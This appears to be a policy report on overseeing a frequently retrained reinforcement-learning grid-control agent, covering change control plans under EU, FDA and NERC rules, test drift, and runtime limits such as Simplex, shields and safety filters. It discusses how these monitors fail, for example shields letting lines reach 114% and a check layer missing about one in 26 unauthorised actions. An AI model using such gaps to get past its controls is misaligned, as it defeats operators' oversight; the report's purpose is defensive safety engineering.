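*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format for documenting systems that developers keep updating. A Reward Report records what the system is optimising, why the designers chose that goal, what they assumed about its effects, and how they will check those assumptions once the system is in use. Developers add to the report whenever they change the design or learn something that contradicts an assumption, whereas most machine learning documentation describes a finished model and its data. The paper's examples include a chatbot, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

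For the grid agent, the developer might record in the August entry that a data centre had connected, that it had added the centre's demand to the simulator, and that it expected no change in how the agent used the batteries in winter. A regulator could check that prediction by running the model. Without the entry, the August update would look like all the others. A Reward Report is limited because the developer writes it and can include only the assumptions it knows it is making, so the report complements the action log but can't replace it.

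Volkova and colleagues propose measures designed for power grids. Companies would keep original and processed data for as long as an AI service runs and for some time afterwards, and would record each decision in its development and who was responsible for it. Contracts between the grid company and its suppliers would set standards for data quality, storage and access. If the developer trains the agent in a simulator, the simulator's supplier would share responsibility and would have to record the assumptions behind the simulator. Volkova and colleagues leave explainability out of their definition of accountability, partly because making a model simple enough to explain often makes it perform worse. That choice suits the replay described above, which doesn't require an explanation from the agent. Their paper covers development in detail but leaves most measures for agents in service to later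 work.

### Trade secrets, attackers and staff

Developers object that wide access would expose trade secrets. EEPower answers that regulators need to know what a system does, what it has authority to do and how well it has performed, but not how it is built. Utilities could supply decision logs and a record of each retraining, similar to the records they keep of changes to relay settings. They could file sensitive details confidentially.

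That is probably enough for routine supervision, but it would have stopped the December investigation at step 4. If the developer had let investigators run old versions on its computers, they could have shown that the August update changed the agent's behaviour, but they needed the training data and the reward to find out why. A fair compromise is to open those records only after an incident, under a duty of confidentiality like the one that already binds European authorities.

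The security objection is stronger. A complete archive would show an attacker which lines the grid depends on and how the agent reacts when they fail. Anyone with a copy of the model could also use it to train an attacking agent, like the one that did the most damage in the tests by Tjhay and colleagues. A regulator that collected such archives from every utility would be a very attractive target.

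Leaving each archive with its own company, on computers with no connection to the control system, avoids creating that target. Inspectors could then visit, or send test cases and receive results, but a regulator would find it harder to notice the same fault at several companies. Removing names and locations from pooled data would reduce the danger, but Volkova and colleagues warn that anonymising data can destroy the relationships between data points. Investigators need those relationships for a replay. For example, they need to know that line 7 runs beside line 12.

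Regulators also lack staff who could use this access. If each of New York's 12 utilities had one agent and updated it weekly, the commission would have 624 new versions a year to oversee. The utilities could run every version on a fixed set of recorded cases and report large differences, while the commission examined a small random sample and any version involved in an incident. The commission could also make utilities pay for independent testers, but it would still need someone who can choose the cases and recognise a bad answer. The need for such staff is greater in Europe, where the national authority may be the first outsider to examine a grid agent.

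## Controlled updates to the model

An inspector who samples versions already in service finds a bad one only after it has run the grid. A regulator could insist on approving each version first, but *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) showed that this creates a dilemma for medical software, called the update problem. If the regulator authorises only the version it reviewed, patients miss later improvements, but if it authorises a program that may keep changing, it is unclear what the approval covers.

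Approving only fixed versions also discourages developers from proposing better ones. Each application takes time and money and suggests that the current product has a weakness, so a developer may prefer to leave a mediocre model in service.

Babic and colleagues think that focusing on whether software is locked or changing overlooks the main risks. A locked model can fail because the mix of cases has shifted, because the right answer for the same measurements has changed, or because the model is unstable. They recommend continuous monitoring instead. The grid company needs monitoring too, but monitoring can't replace testing before release. A doctor can disregard a strange reading from a scanner, but a bad command from the grid agent will already have opened the line by the time monitoring detects it.

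### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The usual compromise is a predetermined change plan. It describes which changes the developer may make and how to test each one, so the regulator approves one plan instead of every version.

The EU's AI Act uses a form of this idea to define a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a change after sale as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

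Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn in service. In the 2024 text published by the European Commission, changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes in advance. It describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits online learning better than a developer's weekly retraining. Weekly updates could still avoid reassessment under the general definition because the developer planned them.

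The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For the grid agent, this means dealing with the missing records of busy afternoons when line 12 stayed closed.

None of these provisions states how precise a plan has to be. A developer might write that it will retrain the agent weekly on new data, then argue that it foresaw every later version. It might instead write that it will retrain weekly, keep the reward and available actions unchanged, and release a version only if it causes no more overloads than the January version in a named set of tests. An inspector could check the August version only against the second plan.

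A working group of early-adopter companies, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, called the definition of substantial modification vague. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. Its user might retrain it on the latest year of applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace its underlying language model. Any of these could change the risk to applicants, and it is hard to tell from the Act which would require a new assessment. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

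Even the word "affects" is unclear, because a change that makes a system more accurate also affects its compliance. Schnurr turns to the Blue Guide, which explains the EU's product rules. The guide's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if the first risk assessment didn't allow for it, it creates a new danger or increases an existing one, and the manufacturer must add safeguards as a result. Such a change requires a full new conformity assessment, although manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. Under this approach, a retrained grid agent would need a full new assessment if it exceeded its assessed limits, but none if it stayed within them.

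Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but saves reassessments later. This choice is less worrying when an outsider reviews it, but the developer of a grid agent assesses its own system, so it can write a permissive plan and approve it itself.

### The FDA's change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of change plans. The agency proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version is dated August 2025. A manufacturer can choose to submit a plan with its application for a device, and the agency reviews the two together. If the manufacturer and the agency can't agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

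FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and the performance the manufacturer expects from each. It also states whether the changes will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same change or each will adapt to its own site.
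- The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and installation. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance, keeps test data away from the people training the model, and includes a plan for monitoring the device afterwards.
- The impact assessment compares the device after each change with the device before any changes. It also considers how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

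One of the agency's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster if accuracy stays above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model, which becomes 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the new version without applying again. Later, it wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug that makes tissue visible. The plan doesn't mention this change, which could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

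A plan of this kind could include retraining the grid agent on last week's records, but not letting the agent disconnect customers, because a planned change has to keep the product within its intended use.

A few manufacturers have reported using these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, on scans from patients who were not in the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Comparing a candidate with both the original targets and the previous version is a sound approach for the grid agent too.

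Most devices change much less. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising them, reports that manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation. It adds that the agency's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. Judging from American experience, they think a plan's real flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One of the five works for Philips, which makes medical devices and would benefit from more flexibility, but the restriction to anticipated changes follows from the design of the plans. They also warn that such plans don't suit AI agents that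 consult databases that other people update. The language-model agent proposed for China's grid would have this problem.

### Rules for vehicles and control rooms

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates for road vehicles. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out which vehicles it affects and whether it affects any function the authority approved. If it does affect an approved function, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. An identification number links the approved functions to particular software versions, so an inspector can check which software a car is running.

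This arrangement would suit frequent retraining, because the authority certifies the process once and then reviews only significant updates. But a good process can still produce a bad version. The regulation also requires a car to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, after a failed or interrupted update. This requirement doesn't protect drivers from an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late.

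NERC, the North American grid reliability body, already has rules for changing control room computers. Its standard CIP-010-4, in force since October 2022, requires grid companies to keep a baseline record of the software on their more important systems. They must authorise each change to that baseline, verify that it hasn't weakened the security controls, and update the record within 30 days. For the highest-impact systems, they must also test changes first where technically feasible and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, during which the hypothetical developer installs five versions of the grid agent.

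The larger gap is that these checks cover only cybersecurity. A new version that opens line 12 on cold evenings could pass them all, because it adds no network port and weakens no password. A company might also argue that a file of model parameters is data and doesn't belong in the baseline. NERC could close both gaps by requiring companies to record the model version and test how it switches lines.

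### What a power grid can't copy

A scanner manufacturer can test its software on thousands of patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. The grid company has only one grid, and nobody can be certain which switching action would have been best in a past situation, so the company relies on a simulator to estimate it. A locked set of grid scenarios also goes out of date faster than a locked set of lung scans, which stays useful for years. A set from January, for example, doesn't include the data centre.

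Carmakers and medical device makers can send an update to a few customers and wait to see how it performs. The grid company can put a new version in control of a single district, but a switching action there can still push power onto lines elsewhere. The FDA can refuse a weak update plan before a device reaches a hospital, whereas nobody outside the company has to approve the plan for a grid agent in Europe or the United States.

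Updating one system can also harm others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores the risk of surgery, and two others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The vendor of the first program retrains it on more recent patients, within an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate for the elderly. The scores now mean something different from the ones the other two programs were tested with, so those programs may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A grid agent that uses a supplier's weather and demand forecasts could have the same problem, so its change plan should treat a new forecasting model as a change to the agent.

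### One release of the grid agent

In the hypothetical example, the data centre connected on a Tuesday in August and the developer installed a retrained agent the following Sunday. A controlled release takes longer. The sequence below is one reasonable arrangement, but no existing rule requires the signatures in it.

| Step | What happens | Who signs | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the data | The developer saves a copy of all records up to Sunday midnight, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes | Developer's data manager | Missing readings, or test cases among the training data |
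| Train a candidate | The developer trains a new version on that copy, with the reward and code named in the plan | Developer's lead engineer | Any departure from the plan |
| Test offline | A separate team runs the candidate and the January version through sealed scenarios for a week | Head of the test team, who doesn't report to the lead engineer | More failures than the January version, or a breach of a fixed safety limit |
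| Run in shadow | The candidate receives live measurements for a week, but its commands go only to a log | Grid company's control room manager | Disagreements with the current version that engineers can't explain |
| Release to a small area | The candidate controls the switches in one district for two weeks | Grid company's head of operations | An overload that the current version would probably have avoided |
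| Monitor | The candidate runs the whole grid while engineers compare its results with the test team's predictions | Grid company's head of operations, each month | Results outside the range that the plan allows |
| Roll back | The control room restores the previous version | Shift supervisor, without asking anyone first | Does not apply |

The developer signs off on how it built the candidate version, and the grid company signs off on letting that version act on the grid. The regulator would sign off on the change plan before the first release, and on any departure from the plan, such as a new reward function. If the regulator had to sign off on every version, it would need far more staff and would soon be approving most versions without reading them.

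The sequence takes about a month, so the old version would have to handle the data centre until September. Until then, the company could limit the agent to giving advice about nearby lines. It could also start a new candidate every Sunday while earlier ones were still in testing, but engineers would be watching several versions at once. Monthly releases are probably better unless the grid is changing unusually fast.

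Running the candidate in shadow reveals some faults that a simulation can miss, such as a measurement that arrives late. It can't show what a series of the candidate's decisions would do. Suppose the candidate would have mistakenly opened line 12 at 5:40 p.m., but the current version left it closed. At 5:45 the candidate receives measurements from a grid where line 12 is still closed, so the log can't show how it would have dealt with its mistake. A shadow run during a week in August also can't show how the candidate would perform on a cold, windless evening.

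For the small-area stage, the company should choose a district that it can supply by another route if the candidate fails. During this stage, two versions of the agent share one grid and each might react to the other's switching, so the test team has to simulate them together as well as separately.

Rolling back restores the previous version of the model but leaves the lines as the candidate set them, so the previous version has to start from a grid state it might never have produced. In August it also has no training on the data centre. The company should rehearse the rollback and keep the previous version, along with the code that prepares its inputs, on its own computers. The shift supervisor needs explicit permission to roll back, and without it may hesitate, as the operators at Yokkaichi did.

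### Drift, lucky passes and overused tests

Suppose the plan accepts a new version if its failure rate is no more than 1% above the previous version's. After 52 releases, the failure rate could be 68% above the starting rate (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68), even though every version met the rule.

Tests can hardly detect such small steps. With independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to observe about 54,000 failures of each version to have an even chance of noticing a 1% increase. To have the same chance of noticing a 68% increase, it would need only about 16 failures of the January version and 27 of the new one. Comparing each candidate with the certified baseline therefore prevents the drift and needs much less data.

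American medical device rules protect the baseline in a similar way. A manufacturer that seeks clearance on the grounds that its product is equivalent to an earlier device must compare it with the version of that device the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a changed version can become a baseline, but only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

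The January version of the grid agent is a good baseline for the conditions it was tested in, but a poor one for the data centre, which it never encountered in training. A candidate could overload lines on every hot afternoon and still do better than the January version. For new conditions, the plan therefore needs a fixed limit on failures as well as a comparison with the baseline.

Another problem is that repeated testing gives unacceptable candidates more chances to pass. Suppose a test passes an unacceptable candidate 5% of the time. If all 52 candidates in a year were unacceptable, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. A competent developer would produce fewer unacceptable candidates, but if one in ten were unacceptable, the chance would still be about 23%.

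| Candidates a year | Chance that at least one bad version passes, if all are unacceptable | The same chance, if one in ten is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (weekly) | 93% | 23% |
| 12 (monthly) | 46% | 6% |
| 4 (quarterly) | 19% | 2% |

To keep the yearly chance of approving a bad update below 5% even if every weekly candidate were bad, each test could pass only about 0.1% of bad candidates. For the target of one failure in 1.2 million decisions, this raises the required number of failure-free simulated decisions from 3.6 million to about 8.3 million. Stricter testing is feasible, since two computers could finish in five days at a tenth of a second per decision. However, these figures assume that each test has an independent chance of catching a fault. If the scenarios never include a cold, windless evening, every test will miss a fault that appears only in those conditions.

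A test also becomes less informative as the developer reuses it. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that would all handle 90% of cases correctly in the long run, and tests each on the same 1,000 cases. By luck, the best of them will score about 91.8%. If the developer reports that score, it will overstate the agent's quality, even though the developer did nothing dishonest. The effect grows if the developer studies the failed cases and adjusts the next candidate to pass them.

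Reusing a test may do less damage in practice than this suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) describes collecting new images for two tests that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to harder images. Those tests contained thousands of examples, though, while the grid company may have only a dozen recorded cold, windless evenings. A developer who learned which of these the agent failed could correct its behavior on those evenings without fixing the general fault.

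The FDA's approach is to sequester the test data. For the grid agent, the separate test team could hold the scenarios and tell the developer only whether the candidate passed. It could use each winter's records to replace scenarios the developer has learned about. Because the developer needs some detail to repair a fault, the team could also reserve some scenarios for the final decision only.

### CrowdStrike and urgent security fixes

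On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, then withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million machines. The resulting crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's analysis that August found that the file relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they didn't depend on the 21st value, so their success was not evidence that the new one was safe.

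Before its July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it treated the file that caused the outage as data and sent it to everyone at once. A grid company could make the same mistake with a parameter file, which can completely change the agent's behavior even if its code stays the same.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. Staged release works best against faults that appear this quickly. It would have missed the grid agent's response to a cold, windless evening unless the first stage had lasted until December. Machines that had crashed often couldn't download CrowdStrike's corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The grid company should therefore be able to restore an old version of the agent even when the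 new one has stopped responding.

CrowdStrike had a reason to release its files quickly, since they help computers recognise new attacks. A grid agent may also need an urgent fix. If someone published a learned attack like the one Tjhay and colleagues simulated, a month of staged testing would leave the grid exposed throughout.

The company can shorten the wait without skipping the tests. With 60 computers, 8.3 million simulated decisions take about four hours. A day in shadow mode and a few hours in one district would still expose the sort of fault that crashed the Windows machines. The change plan should describe this faster route in advance and specify who may use it, because otherwise staff will start to treat every update as urgent.

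Security repairs are easier to check when they are released separately from retrained models. If a repair changes only the software around the model, the agent should still make the same decisions given the same inputs. The developer can run the repaired version on the 105,000 decisions recorded over the past year and investigate any difference. This check does not work if the same release also contains a retrained model, because some decisions are supposed to differ.

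There is also less reason to rush an update to a grid agent than to antivirus software. An office computer has to keep working while it waits for protection, but the grid company can usually take control away from the agent until a tested fix is ready. NERC's rules allow time even for security patches, giving companies 35 days to assess a patch and another 35 to install it or make a plan for reducing the risk.

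### Online learning under a change plan

European law allows a change plan to cover online learning. Schnurr reads Article 43(4) as exempting such changes if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The FDA's guidance also allows automatic changes that differ from site to site. With online learning, each new version is hard to test because it starts acting as soon as it is created.

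A plan for controlled updates can work if the agent learns only a few numbers. Suppose the grid agent's policy stays frozen, but the agent may adjust its estimate of how much current each of ten lines can carry by up to 5% in either direction. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values takes 1,024 runs. The developer can also test combinations in between and make the software stop adjusting at the limits. A small neural network with 10,000 parameters would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of highest and lowest values, a number more than 3,000 digits long.

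The plan must limit how fast the agent's adjustable parameters may change and define when the agent must return to its tested values. The loss of an X-15 showed that having few adjustable parameters is not enough on its own.

A developer could instead save a copy of the learning agent every hour and test each copy automatically, which would produce 8,760 candidates a year. If one in ten were unacceptable and the test passed 5% of those, about 44 bad versions would enter service each year. The developer could make the test stricter, but it would have only an hour to run, which would leave no time for a useful period in shadow.

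The more practical choice is to let a copy of the agent learn continuously without sending commands. Every month the developer would freeze the copy and put it through the normal release sequence. The version that controls the grid would stay fixed between releases, so this is not online learning in the strict sense. It also gives up the main benefit of online learning, adapting to unexpected events within minutes. An agent that adjusts all its parameters while in control could still have a plan, but because nobody could test every version it might become, the plan would have to limit the commands the agent may send.

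## Automatic limits on the agent's actions

Runtime enforcement limits an agent's commands while it is in service. A separate mechanism checks each proposed action before it takes effect, and blocks or alters any that would fall outside the permitted envelope, the set of states and actions that the mechanism allows. For example, the envelope might include every arrangement of switches in which no line carries more than its limit. Engineers can build the mechanism without knowing how the agent chooses its commands, so the same mechanism can check both current and later versions of the agent.

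### Fines, alarms and reward penalties

Laws are enforced against companies, usually after the harm has occurred. The prospect of a fine may make a developer more careful, but a fine can't reconnect a power line that the agent has already disconnected.

An alarm is faster, but it depends on someone who can respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor shouting the same over the radio. An automatic system, fitted to the aircraft less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

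Developers can also subtract points from the agent's reward when a line overloads, but this only discourages overloads and doesn't prevent them. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, and an action has a 1% chance of causing an overload but gains 2 points by reducing battery wear. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the agent scores better by taking the risk. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse that choice, but the agent would still take a 0.1% risk for the same gain. Su and colleagues report that such penalties often fail to enforce the physical limits of power systems. Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the penalty during training, also tends to leave minor violations.

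Blocking an action before it happens is a stronger measure, but the check can miss some unauthorised actions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate layer of checks between a robot's planning software and its movements. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so about one in 26 got through.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

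The Simplex architecture grew out of factory managers' fear of updating their software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers update only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the updated ones and the improvement has no effect. If they update a majority and the new version has a bug, the vote selects the faulty output.

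Simplex instead pairs the new software with a simpler controller that engineers already trust. For the hypothetical grid agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the grid inside the envelope from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback controller takes over before the agent's command reaches a switch.

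The check in step 3 requires that the next state be within limits and that the fallback controller still be able to keep the system within them from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW, its load is rising by 3 MW every five minutes, and the fallback controller needs ten minutes to bring a generator online. The load will rise by 6 MW in that time, so the fallback has to take over by the time the load reaches 94 MW.

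Engineers can compute the safe region in advance or let the monitor simulate the fallback's response each time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, computing it in advance can become intractable for complex systems, while simulation copes better with changed conditions but depends on accurate forecasts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that there is no universal rule for when to switch, so engineers have to design one for each system.

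Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth and wear out the equipment. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version returns control to the neural network and can retrain it while the system runs, to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Safety standards mostly exclude such online learning, but here a mechanism that doesn't learn stands between the network and the equipment.

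Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. This allows a more capable fallback, even a second neural network, but makes the safety case depend more on the monitor.

### Shielding: removing actions that break a rule

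A shield leaves the agent in control but removes some of its options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one from a rule in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time. A rule might forbid the grid agent from opening two lines within 15 minutes, or from opening line 12 when that would overload line 7.

Software combines the rule with a simplified model of the grid. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every action that would break the rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. During operation, the shield removes those actions from the agent's list, and the agent chooses the best remaining one.

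In the hypothetical December outage, a shield with the rule about line 7 would have removed opening line 12 from the agent's options, and the agent would have discharged the batteries, its close second choice. Customers would have kept their power if someone had thought to write the rule and the shield's model had predicted the overload.

The method's main drawback, as the 2017 paper acknowledges, is that it needs that model. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. The method is harder to apply to a large grid. Su and colleagues warn that the rules grow rapidly in number and complexity with the size of the system. Engineers would have to simplify a regional grid heavily before software could process it.

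### Safety filters: making the smallest change

Shields suit choices such as opening or closing a switch. Where the agent sets a quantity, such as how fast a battery charges, an enforcer can adjust the command instead of rejecting it. A safety filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed. A common version uses a control barrier function, written h, which measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the envelope and zero at the edge. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) gives the condition for each step as

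h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now),

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The command may therefore use up no more than a fraction γ of the remaining margin. If the system starts inside the envelope and some permitted command always exists, it stays inside.

For example, suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 90 MW. With γ set to 0.5, at least 5 MW of the 10 MW margin must remain after the next step, so the flow may not exceed 95 MW. The agent proposes charging a battery at 20 MW. Each megawatt of charging adds 0.4 MW to the line, so this would raise the flow by 8 MW to 98 MW. The filter cuts the charging rate to 12.5 MW, which brings the flow to 95 MW. If the flow rises to the maximum allowed at each step, the next two maximums are 97.5 MW and 98.75 MW. The flow can approach 100 MW but never pass it.

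This assumes exact predictions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tightening the condition to allow for errors up to a known maximum. If the predicted flow can be wrong by up to 3 MW, the filter can allow a predicted flow of at most 92 MW, because the real flow could be 95 MW. The battery may then charge at 5 MW.

The allowance for error restricts the agent more than it first appears to, because the filter applies it at every step. Once the margin falls to 3/γ megawatts, the agent can't raise the flow any further.

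| γ | Highest next flow from 90 MW, with exact predictions | Highest predicted flow from 90 MW, with errors of up to 3 MW | Highest steady flow with that allowance, if the predictions prove correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 97 MW | 97 MW |
| 0.5 | 95 MW | 92 MW | 94 MW |
| 0.1 | 91 MW | 88 MW | 70 MW |

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a range for this setting, from a permissive check at 1 to early intervention near 0. A cautious company might choose 0.1 and find that its agent can use only 70% of the line's capacity. Better predictions would recover more of the unused capacity than a higher setting would, without reducing safety.

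The 2026 paper on non-myopic filtering points out another weakness of standard filters, which minimise each correction without accounting for how it affects the corrections needed later. On the grid, such a filter might trim the battery's charging slightly at each of six steps when one larger cut at the start would have disturbed the plan less.

### Results from simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment on grid switching. Malik trained agents on a simulated grid of 14 substations, then tested them there and on a much larger simulated grid not used in training. In the two-level version, a high-level policy proposes a change to the grid's layout and a separate layer carries it out. Before each action, a safety shield simulates the next step. If any line would exceed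 98% of its limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing.

| Test | Agent | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid after losing a line | Single-level, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid after losing a line | Single-level, shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid after losing a line | Two-level, shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
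| Large grid | Single-level, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level, shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield clearly helped the single-level agent survive the loss of a line. But lines still reached an average peak of 114% of their limit, even though the shield was supposed to block any action that would leave a line above 98%. This may be partly because the shield replaces every blocked action with doing nothing. If losing one line has pushed another to 120%, for example, the shield blocks an action that would bring it down to 105%. The 114% average peak contradicts Malik's claim that safety is guaranteed at runtime whatever the quality of the policy.

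The results on the large grid are weaker evidence for shielding than Malik suggests, because the agent with no shield also survived every step, so the shield had little to prevent. The test's 200 steps would cover less than 17 hours if each step lasted five minutes, as in RTE's contest. The shield also used the simulator itself to predict the next step, so it had a far better model than any grid company has.

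Others need to check Malik's preprint, which describes the "shield only" agent as a trained policy in one place and as random choices in another, and still contains a note about inserting the missing charts. A shield only removes bad actions, so the agent still has to choose good ones. In normal conditions on the small grid, an agent choosing randomly with a shield lasted 102 steps, compared with 164 for a trained agent without one.

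*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested Simplex on a microgrid, a small local network with its own power sources. It used what it calls a realistic model with several types of energy source, and combined a neural controller with a mathematically derived switching rule. The trusted controller took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The specified limits held even when an attacker altered the neural controller's inputs, and retraining the neural controller in service prevented later violations. The researchers wrote the equations for the whole system by hand, which is feasible for a microgrid but much harder for a region where customers keep connecting new equipment.

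### Real cooling plants

Google has used layered limits on real equipment since at least 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an agent that takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how each possible action would affect energy use and temperature. The agent discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the best of the others against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the agent violates a limit, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also override the agent at any time.

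The agent changed while these limits stayed in place. Over nine months, its energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% as its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. This makes it the closest real example of what a regulator might want from a grid agent, although Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected a command. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Google. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the agent was running several sites, but based this on Google's announcement.

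Researchers disagree about whether this agent used reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues say it did, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a public primary source. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict results and a search for the best action, which would also fit ordinary predictive control. The limits check commands from either kind of software, so the disagreement doesn't affect them.

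*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane that cut energy use by about 9% on a university campus and 13% in a mixed-use building. The agent set targets for the existing controllers and handed control back to them when it could find no safe action.

Buildings warm up slowly, so the old controls have time to correct a mistake in cooling. A fault at one site also doesn't spread to the next. Power flows, by contrast, change almost instantly after a switching action. Su and colleagues found that real projects so far are mostly small and low-risk. DeepThermal is an exception in size, having optimised combustion at four large coal-fired power stations in China. However, it relies on Lagrangian penalties during training, so its record is not evidence that runtime enforcement works.

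### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Financial regulators already require automatic limits on software whose behaviour they don't approve in advance. Since 2011, the US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has required brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

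The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, is more specific. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price limits, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The US rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch, although regulators and exchanges have encouraged firms to have one. The EU regulation requires firms to test their algorithms, but neither it nor the US rule requires a regulator to approve each new version.

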